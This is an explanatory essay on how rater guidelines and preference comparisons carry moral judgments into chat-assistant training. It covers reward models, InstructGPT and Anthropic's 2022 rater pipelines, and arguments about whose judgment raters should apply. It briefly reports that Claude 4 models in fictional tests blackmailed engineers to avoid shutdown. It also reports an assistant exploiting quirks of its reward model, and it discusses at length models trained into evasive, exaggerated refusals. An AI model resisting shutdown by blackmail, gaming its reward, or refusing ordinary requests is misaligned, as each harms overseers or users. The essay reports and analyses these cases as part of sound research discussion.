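# How moral judgments enter assistant training through rater guidelines and preference comparisons

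## How a rater's judgment becomes model behaviour

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that first learn from text and are then trained to answer requests usefully and acceptably. Much of this later training relies on raters, people whom a company pays to judge model responses. Raters usually follow rater guidelines, written instructions on what to look for and how to decide, and their most common task is to choose between two responses to the same request. Companies use these choices to improve accuracy and tone. They also use them to teach an assistant what to refuse and what to write without objection, and raters doing that part of the work are making moral judgments, even if nobody describes the task that way.

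The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the collection of these choices as one of the method's most opaque parts, and much of the public detail still comes from two 2022 papers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the corresponding work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Companies now also use AI feedback, in which a model following written principles does the comparing, as in *Constitutional AI* (2022), but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data among the text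 that the company used in reinforcement learning.

In a hypothetical case, a user whose flatmate owes money asks an assistant to write her a message threatening to tell her boss that she is a drug addict unless she repays the debt. Response A is the message with the threat. Response B is a refusal with a lecture about blackmail. Response C is a firm demand for payment, with an amount and a date but no threat. Which one the assistant writes depends on its training.

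### From pretrained model to assistant

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given the flatmate request, it might produce the threat or a forum argument about unpaid debts, since both occur in the kind of text it learned from.

The first correction comes from example answers. OpenAI's raters wrote the kind of responses the company wanted, and the company trained its pretrained model, GPT-3, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. (Anthropic's 2022 work skipped this step.) But writing good answers by hand is slow, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes. So in the next step, raters only compare answers. At OpenAI, a rater ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The team then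 split each ranking into pairs, which gave six comparisons for four responses and thirty-six for nine. At Anthropic, the rater chatted with the model, received two responses at each turn and picked one.

These choices train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the score. Developers often make it from a copy of the language model with a new final layer. They need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores, s₁ and s₂:

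P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, e⁻¹ is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will prefer the firm demand to the lecture. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training compares this prediction with a rater's choice. If the rater chose C, the training step slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the rater chose B, the step narrows the gap, with a push almost three times as strong, because the predicted probability of that choice was lower.

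The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A score therefore shows how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt, not whether it is acceptable. Lambert similarly notes that a response labelled as chosen need not be good, only better than the alternatives the rater saw.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, without human labels. A rater who marked a blackmail note as the worse response thereby influences what the assistant writes for someone who wants to frighten an ex-partner into returning a laptop, even if no rater has seen such a case.

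The reward model is only an estimate of what raters would choose, and it is most reliable for the kind of responses they compared. Developers therefore subtract from its score a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from the model it started as. To test how far the estimate holds, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one reward model while scoring it with the other. The two sets of scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that part of the assistant's gain now came from quirks of one reward model and was not supported by the other half of the raters' choices.

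*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and instead adjust the assistant directly to make the chosen response in each pair more probable and the rejected one less. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but scores each response by how much more probable that response has become than it was under the starting model.

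### Where the moral judgment enters

The rater's choice is the obvious place, but the company has settled a good deal before it and settles more afterwards.

The choice of prompts matters because a reward model gets its moral content mostly from requests that raise a moral question. Ouyang and colleagues report that only 1.1% of the prompts in the training set for OpenAI's reward model asked for a moral judgment, and that 6.9% contained sensitive material. Anthropic sought out difficult requests by inviting raters to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. Gaps in coverage can lead to harmful behaviour. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted overwhelmingly of chat, without cases in which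 the model used tools.

The result also depends on which responses the rater is given to compare. If the model produces only A and B, a rater who has to name the more harmful one picks A, and training then favours B, the refusal with a lecture. C can't win because it isn't in the comparison. Bai and colleagues had a related problem because their harmlessness conversations continued from whichever response the rater had marked as more harmful. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but they thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

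The effect of a rater's choice also depends on the question asked. A rater asked which response is more helpful could reasonably choose A, since it does exactly what the user wants. Asked which is more harmful, the same rater chooses A again, but this time the choice counts against it. Anthropic asked the two questions in separate tasks, and the answers conflicted so strongly that reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance at predicting the other.

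Guidelines differ in how much they leave to raters' judgment. Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, while OpenAI wrote definitions. OpenAI's instructions for evaluating finished models classify threatening language as harmful and, for most tasks, put harmlessness above helpfulness, so A ranks last. But OpenAI had told raters labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user first. A conscientious rater could therefore have ranked A near the top during training and at the bottom during evaluation without changing their moral opinions.

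The label leaves out the rater's reason. A rater may prefer C to A because blackmail is a crime or because C reads better, and the reward model receives the same label either way. The label also leaves out most of the information about how strong the preference was. Anthropic's raters could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

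How a lab checks its raters determines whose choices reach the training set. OpenAI screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, both on rankings and on flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the labels still contained a good deal of disagreement after screening. Anthropic spot-checked its raters' writing but did not filter them by their choices.

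When raters disagree, the effect on the reward model depends on which of their choices the company keeps. Suppose five raters compare B and C, and three prefer C. If the company keeps only the majority verdict, the reward model receives a single label preferring C, which doesn't limit how far apart the two scores should move. If the company keeps all five choices, the best fit is a predicted probability of 0.6 that a rater prefers C, which corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.4. The two dissenters then still have some effect on the scores, although reinforcement learning will push the assistant towards C in both cases. When only one rater sees each pair, the reward model itself combines the raters' judgments by fitting a single scoring rule to the choices of people who may disagree.

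### Datasets about ethics

Researchers have also built datasets specifically of moral judgments. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 labelled examples on subjects such as justice and commonsense morality. To keep only clear-cut cases, they had additional workers relabel the items and discarded those with low agreement. They meant the dataset to measure a model's ethical knowledge and thought it too small to instil any. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model, Delphi, to judge everyday acts, using 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Delphi rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad, and it was correct on 92.8% of unseen examples, against 60.2% for GPT-3.

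Data of this kind could provide a judgment on sending the threat, but it has much less bearing on the choice between B and C, which concerns how an assistant should treat a person who has asked for something wrong. People probably disagree about that often enough that the ETHICS filter would have removed such cases. Rater comparisons routinely include them, and nobody has to state the principle behind a choice. The two approaches have since become more similar. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental Claude models on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, though a model rather than a rater wrote the answers, guided by Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values.

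### What a rater's choice should express

A company can run every step of this pipeline without deciding what the rater's choice represents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for that choice.

A rater may extend the designers' judgment, answering as the designers would if they had time to read every response. If the designers think such a rater ranked two responses in the wrong order, they have no reason to let the ranking stand. A rater may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, in which case the designers would be irrational to ignore a judgment merely because they disagree with it. Or a rater may exercise authority, in which case the designers have a reason to act on the choice whether or not it is correct, much as they would with the result of a vote.

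Coyne thinks this sort of authority requires a random or representative group of raters, rather than a lone rater, and a company that consents to be bound by the group. The group then works as a kind of small legislature. To the objection that the raters' independence is a fiction because the company hires them and words the question, Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that operate at arm's length from them. The comparison shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that any AI company has adopted it.

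The roles lead to different pipelines:

| Role | Choosing raters | Instructing them | Checking the labels | Merging the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would; remove those who diverge too much | Ask which response best fits company policy | Gold labels (answers the company fixes in advance) or inter-rater agreement | A single verdict; disagreement counts as noise |
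| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Ask what is true or harmful, given what the rater knows | Inter-rater agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask whether most people would find the response offensive | Neither gold labels nor inter-rater agreement | The share of raters on each side |
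| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask whether the system should be able to produce the response | Neither gold labels nor inter-rater agreement | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

Agreement among raters is a good sign when they have a single standard to match, whether the designers' own or the facts. When the raters represent a population, high agreement may only mean that the company hired similar people. How a company treats the three-to-two split over B and C also depends on the raters' role. If it wants them to extend its own judgment, it would ask which response its designers would have picked, and could set aside the three votes for C. If it wants to know the community's view, it would record 60% support for C. If it had handed over authority and accepted majority rule, it would be bound to C. Coyne finds that actual pipelines often mix these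 roles, sometimes incoherently.

In a fourth view, the company instead writes specific rules, such as one against threatening statements, and asks raters whether a response breaks any of them. Coyne counts this as a form of evidence, since it treats a violation as something for the rater to detect. Under the rule against threatening statements, a rater would mark A as a violation and pass both B and C, without having to decide which of those two is better to write.

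## The view that raters should apply the company's judgment

A company could treat its raters much as a shop treats staff who apply its refunds policy. Staff may find the policy too strict, but their job is to decide each case as the shop would. Similarly, a rater comparing the threat to the flatmate with the refusal and the firm demand would set aside their own preference and try to work out which response the company would choose.

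### Why a company would want this

Someone has to answer for what the assistant writes. If it drafts a blackmail note, the victim can complain to the company or sue it, but can do nothing about a rater who compared two responses months earlier. Coyne argues that when raters extend the designers' judgment, responsibility stays entirely with the company. A company that treats raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public can excuse itself by claiming it had good reason not to interfere. Coyne is especially worried about companies that advertise this independence while still steering their raters. Coyne also thinks that a company has its own interests in how its assistant talks, such as protecting its reputation, and that these matter a good deal for style and less for other things.

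But the company's responsibility doesn't by itself show that raters should apply the company's judgment. A company could ask raters for their own moral opinions, overrule them where it disagreed, and still be responsible for the result, just as a carmaker that relies on an outside crash-test laboratory is still responsible for the car.

Consistency is a better reason to tell raters the company's answer in advance. If some raters reward a lecture about blackmail and others penalise it, the assistant's behaviour depends partly on who happened to label which pair. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes an example from the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A response that supplies the plan complies with the Spec, and one that dwells on whether such a business is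 ethical violates it. A rater who thinks selling cigarettes is wrong might prefer the second response, but can still tell which one OpenAI wants.

A company can also publish a rule of this kind, and outsiders can then object to it. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec since the first version in 2024. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false premises. Outsiders can't inspect raters' private moral sense the way they can inspect a published rule, and the company can hardly change it without hiring different people.

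### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters

InstructGPT is the clearest historical example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, and they gave candidates a screening test:

- Candidates flagged prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had labelled the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
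- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The selection used a 75% cutoff for agreement with the researchers and a soft cutoff of 6 for the written answers. The researchers acknowledged that the final choices were subjective.

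Most of this test favours people who already judge as the researchers do. The question about cultural groups instead tests for knowledge the researchers may lack, and Coyne counts it as a minor inconsistency in a pipeline otherwise built to extend the designers' judgment. That seems a little strict, because a company may want its raters to recognise insults that its own staff would miss, and a rater who catches one is doing what the company wants. Coyne accepts in principle that designers can want raters to follow a community's standards.

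After the selection, the researchers trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to make close communication easier, and they rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they wrote that the model reflected the raters' preferences but also "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy those of OpenAI. They added that they were not claiming that researchers, raters or customers were the right source of preferences.

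The arrangement came from earlier work on summarising text, which Coyne places in the same tradition. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) explained the task to raters through instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". This is a modest claim for summaries, but InstructGPT applied the method to a much wider range of requests, some on controversial subjects.

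### What the instructions put first

The instructions for evaluating finished models defined a harmless response as one that should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Raters were normally to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. They were to reverse that order only if one response was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. If two responses were harmful in different ways, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the people affected, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the decision depended partly on their own preferences.

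The researchers first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text. They instead asked about narrower signs of harm, such as whether a response denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

Ouyang and colleagues described truthfulness and harmlessness as "what we really care about", but the raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training comparisons. This was because a model that put harmlessness first would have to refuse some requests, the requests it should refuse would differ between applications, and it might start refusing innocent requests as well. The researchers left decisions about refusals to later work.

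This affected the model's moral behaviour. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave tips, including bribing or threatening an employee. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers thought that following harmful instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

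A rater's label may not always express the company's judgment. If raters followed the training instructions faithfully, their labels would have reflected a temporary design decision, and in cases like the theft request, that decision conflicted with what the designers said they valued.

### How far the raters agreed

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, against 72.6% for the raters who produced the training data, with a margin of 1.5 points. A company that regards disagreement as error can interpret the figure with a simple model. Suppose that every pair has one answer that the company would give, and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

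p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so each rater would match the company's answer about 84% of the time, and the majority of three would match it about 93%. On this reading, the company can reduce the error a good deal by paying for more labels.

Raters would also agree about 72.5% of the time if they agreed on all of the easiest 45% of pairs and split evenly over the other 55%. In that case, more labels wouldn't help with the hard pairs, because the majority would depend on which raters happened to be asked. The overall figure doesn't show which explanation is right. It is also weak evidence about moral questions in particular, because only a small share of the prompts raised them.

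OpenAI hired a second group of raters through the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), more often than the screened raters did. Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore did not appear to make the group more uniform.

The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of its training raters, but weak evidence that other people would endorse its moral judgments. The held-out raters came from the same labour market, and GPT-3 was a weak baseline. It often failed to treat a request as a request, and it responded to the question about stealing from a grocery store with a list of other questions. Someone could disagree with OpenAI on every contested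 moral issue and still prefer InstructGPT for drafting emails. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

### What OpenAI says about raters and the Model Spec

In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to have the people who carry out its RLHF work follow the Spec, both researchers and what it called "AI trainers". The first draft drew partly on documentation the company was already using.

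The company's later statements are less direct about raters. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company is training its models to align with the document's principles. In 2026, OpenAI called the Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and described its examples and lists of considerations as aids for "models (and humans)" in grey areas. It does not explain there which parts raters see, or whether it tests raters against answers derived from the Spec. It is reasonable to think that the Spec influences the guidelines raters receive, but it is unclear how closely those guidelines follow it. The Spec may also influence models without going through raters, since OpenAI said in 2024 that it would explore how far models could learn from the document directly.

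A rater who applied the Spec would have to consider more than harm. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage, so a response could count as worse because it embarrassed the company. The rater would also need to know who had asked for what, because some rules are fixed but many are defaults that users or developers can change. The Spec has a default against abusive language, for example, but a user who asks for a comic roast should generally get one.

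Publishing a rule is of limited use if nobody can tell whether the models follow it. In early 2025, OpenAI began collecting prompts to test this (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025), and Guo and Wolfe presented a fuller set of tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should also describe the processes they use to make models adhere to such documents. Where those processes include raters' judgments, the raters' guidelines would be an obvious thing to include.

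### Whether a few people's values should reach everyone

An assistant trained on company judgment spreads the values of a small group of employees to a very large number of users. Coyne sees a risk of elitism and paternalism in this, and OpenAI seems to accept part of the point. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) begins by stating that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone.

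Defenders can reply that raters have no better claim to decide than the company does. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their contractors were clearly unrepresentative of the people their models affected, and they thought it impossible to train one system that matched everyone's preferences. If somebody's judgment has to prevail, there is a case for choosing an organisation that the public can identify and hold to account.

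A company can also decide to keep its own moral views out of many answers. Under the tobacco rule, for example, the assistant should help without judging the user's business. OpenAI argues that it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's idea of what is good for society. This is a fair answer to some of the worry about paternalism, but somebody still has to decide where the restraint ends, and that is a moral judgment too. Few people will mind that users can't override the rule against helping to build a bomb, but people are likely to disagree much more about rules on sexual content or political persuasion.

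OpenAI has tested how closely its rules match other people's views. For *Collective alignment*, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

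The result suggests that the Spec is not very far from what these participants wanted, but 80% may overstate the agreement. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preference data, which may have brought its reading of the text closer to the participants' views. The gaps appeared on subjects where the objection is strongest.

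OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants could influence these decisions, but OpenAI made them. This is acceptable to someone who cares mainly about accountability, because the company is still responsible for the decisions. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks contested public questions need public consent. On political controversies, Coyne favours binding input from the community over company judgment.

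### Judgments that nobody wrote down

Raters can't apply a judgment that the company has not communicated or has not formed. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT's instruction to make sure responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take "harmless" to mean harmless under company policy, in their own opinion, or by the standards of a community, and the labels may mix all three. OpenAI's definition of harmlessness narrowed the choice, but the same instructions ended by telling raters to use their best judgment.

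A company may not have a single judgment for raters to apply. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), about as often as InstructGPT's raters did. The researchers were judging summaries, but they would probably not agree much more often about moral dilemmas.

The Model Spec has the same problem despite its length. OpenAI calls it "inherently underspecified" and points to the statement that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Readers could interpret that statement differently and produce different rankings. Internal reviewers could explain the intended meaning, but not for the hundreds of thousands of rankings the research required.

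The best reply is that the company doesn't have to rely on written rules alone. Screening finds people who already tend to decide as the designers would. Worked examples show them how to handle borderline cases, and a chat room lets them ask about unforeseen ones. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which also needs clarifications and rulings before people can apply it to messy cases. This seems right. Employees in most organisations learn much of what their employer wants in roughly this way, and the InstructGPT project shows that a company can do it with about 40 full-time raters. But it is harder with thousands of raters who work through several vendors and rarely speak to a researcher.

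Relying on private answers and screening to keep raters consistent also weakens one of the reasons for preferring company judgment, because critics can learn less from the published rules about what raters actually apply. A researcher who answers a new question in the chat room may be making the company's judgment on the spot, and the public never sees the answer. OpenAI says that its public Spec is consistent with the behaviour it intends but may omit details. A company could reduce the problem by publishing its most important rulings, as courts do. The worked examples in the Spec already serve this purpose for a small number of cases.

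## The view that raters should use their own sense of harm

A company could avoid making many of these rulings by asking raters what they themselves find harmful. A rater comparing the responses to the flatmate request would then report which one seems worse to them, without guessing which one the company would choose.

### Why a company might leave harm undefined

Almost anyone can see that the blackmail note is worse than the firm demand, but writing a definition of harm that gets every such pair right is much harder. A simple ban on threats would also rule out "pay by Friday or I'll go to the small claims court", which most people would consider fair. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage over other methods in cases like this, where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules.

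A group of raters may also notice harms that a single guideline author would miss. Someone who has lived with an addict might see that the note could lead the flatmate to relapse as well as lose her job. Coyne connects this with standpoint epistemology, the philosophical view that people in a given social position can often foresee harms to themselves that outsiders overlook. On this argument, a company needs raters with a wide range of experience more than it needs raters who match the population's proportions.

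A company that doesn't define harm also seems to impose less of its own morality on users. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim "to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean, but their reason was practical. They were testing training methods, and raters' common sense was good enough for that. They said they had avoided the question of how deployed assistants should behave, and they thought researchers shouldn't be the only people to answer it. Their project is the clearest historical example of letting raters use their own sense of harm, but they did not argue that a company should build its products this way.

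### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

In the harmlessness task, which researchers call red teaming, raters tried to get a language model to help with something harmful or to use toxic language. Each conversation continued from the response they had picked as more harmful. The researchers warned raters that they might see upsetting material and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. In their guidance on helpfulness, they told raters that "lying isn't helpful".

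Most of the raters came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers invited US workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification, after spot checks suggested that the general and international pools produced worse data. From their most prolific raters, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, they kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

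The researchers added raters from Upwork and ended up with about 30 "select" raters who received regular work. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and mainly did red teaming, so the harmlessness comparisons may have come from a wider group than the helpfulness ones.

The harmlessness set contained about 44,000 comparisons and the helpfulness set about 118,000. Raters made 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons with an early version of the assistant and 2,000 with a version that wrote several responses and used a reward model to choose among them. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the harmlessness comparisons probably came from around 11,000 conversations.

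The researchers labelled about 320 test examples themselves and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. They had also asked raters to review one another's conversations, but found that agreement was a bad guide to quality. Choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, and raters who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A company that dismissed raters for disagreeing with their colleagues could therefore lose the people working on the hardest moral cases.

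The researchers wrote to the select group of raters every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, to give guidance and discuss difficult edge cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the raters' own judgments with the researchers', though perhaps the project needed that.

### Why the comparisons favoured refusals

Suppose a rater in this task asks for the message to the flatmate, receives B, the refusal with a lecture, and C, the firm demand for payment, and has to pick the more harmful one. B contains nothing that could hurt the flatmate, while C might upset her and gives the rater an opening to ask for something nastier in the next message. The rater could reasonably pick C, and the reward model would then learn to score B above C.

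A rater who thought both responses were harmless would probably mark the weakest possible preference. Bai and colleagues dropped those comparisons, so the reward model would not have been trained on this judgment. The harmlessness data could therefore teach the model that B is better than C, but was unlikely to teach it the opposite. B at least explains what is wrong with blackmail, but a bare "I can't answer that" would do just as well in this task and would be easier for a model to learn.

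Something like this happened at an earlier stage of the project, when many of the models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Some of this survived in the later model. When the researchers asked it how to get rid of homeless people, it replied that it didn't understand the question. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published later in 2022, attributes the problem to raters who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. It adds that after one objectionable request, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

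This problem was worse because each conversation continued from the response the rater picked. After a rater picked the blackmail note, the next comparison was between replies in a conversation where the assistant had already written one. Raters rarely saw an assistant that had refused to write the threat and now had to deal with an angry user. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their data contained almost no examples of this beyond the first turn.

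The researchers chose this design because some raters had become confused and made mistakes in early versions, which asked them to choose the less harmful response while trying to provoke a harmful one. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they planned to ask raters for the best possible response in future.

That change of question probably matters more than the direction of the conversation. If raters had continued from the less harmful response, they could still have preferred B to C every time, because refusing is often the safest answer to a question about harm alone. The raters may have answered sensibly, but the question wasn't a good way to find out how an assistant should behave.

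### When many judgments are better than one

Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. The best-known argument for this kind of hope comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, vote between two options, that one option is correct, and that each person independently picks it with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is:

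P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here, k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people cast them. If p is 0.6, the majority in a group of 5 is right about 68% of the time, in a group of 25 about 85%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If p is 0.4, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

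Anthropic's raters did not vote on each pair, so only the reward model combined their judgments. If one rater mistakenly marked a blackmail note as harmless, the error would have had little effect as long as others had judged similar notes correctly. This averaging depends on much the same conditions as Condorcet's vote: the raters must be right more often than wrong, make reasonably independent mistakes, and be trying to find the same answer.

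People's errors are not always independent, even when they never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and circumstances usually make errors correlated. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that this correlation can reduce or even reverse the benefit of a larger group. Anthropic's raters worked mostly through one marketplace in one country, and all answered the same question about harm.

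A few people also did most of the work. If 20 people supply 80% of the data in equal shares, each supplies 4%. A common measure of a group's effective size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which here is at most 1/(20 × 0.04²), or about 31 equally busy raters. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative figure), those 31 raters would reduce error about as much as 4 independent ones, and even a thousand would reduce it only about as much as 5. Thousands of extra comparisons would help the reward model learn what these people thought, but would do much less to correct a mistake they shared. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) also shows that a simple average of a crowd's judgments is not always wise when the crowd is not a uniform random sample, although some rule for combining those judgments would be.

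The raters agreed with the researchers 63% of the time, which is better than the 50% that guessing would produce. But this is an average over many kinds of comparison, and people who judge well overall can still be wrong about one kind most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but lie. The choice between a refusal and a careful answer may be a similar case. If the aim was to find the better response, most raters in the harmlessness task may have been wrong about B and C, in which case hiring more of them would have made the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

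Jury theorems assume that there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. This is plausible when raters judge whether instructions for making a poison would work, and perhaps also when they compare the blackmail note with the firm demand. The assumption is less clearly true for B and C. One rater may care most about sparing the flatmate distress, and another about helping someone recover their money. If neither has made a mistake, averaging their judgments removes no error and produces a compromise that perhaps neither would accept.

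In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues made a related objection to Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced verdicts to judge everyday acts. They argued that an average of moral judgments is a poor substitute for ethics, because people develop their norms through debate and dissent. The same objection applies to rater comparisons, since a rater who thinks the usual view of blackmail is too lenient can cast one vote for a stricter response but can't give the reward model their reasons.

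Two of the reasons for leaving harm undefined also conflict. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that people often want to consult the public because they are unsure whether moral questions have correct answers. The jury theorem assumes that such answers exist. A company that declines to define harm because of this uncertainty can't easily claim that its crowd is good at finding the truth about harm. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could also use the theorem, by voting among themselves.

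### What defenders can reply

Defenders can rely on the claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this much more plausible than the claim that a large crowd is almost certain to be right, which it rejects as untenable. It suggests a weaker condition, that people are competent more often than not across the situations they face. That seems to fairly describe how ordinary adults judge many red-teaming conversations, since most can see what is wrong with helping to plan a robbery without a theory of ethics.

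There is also some evidence that averaging worked. The largest reward model learned from the raters' choices but agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if training had removed some of the raters' individual mistakes. But with about 320 examples, each agreement figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

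The reward model did better on a separate set of comparisons that the researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the response they considered better 86% of the time, while another research group had reported a mean human score of 75%. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary raters can teach a model distinctions that nobody has defined for the raters. But the researchers decided which answers were correct, so the result also shows that the raters' sense of harm was close to the company's on these examples. It doesn't show who was right where they differed.

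Defenders of this view can blame evasive refusals on the question raters were asked and keep the rest of the approach. A company could ask which response is best overall, as Bai and colleagues planned to do, and still let raters decide how much harm matters. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told the raters who evaluated its models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. This seems a sensible correction, but it moved part of the decision back to the company, because its researchers had decided that evasiveness was a fault.

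Another possible reply is that raters only need to report what their community considers harmful, which doesn't require a moral truth. But the raters would then need to be a representative sample, and Anthropic chose its regular raters for their productivity and writing.

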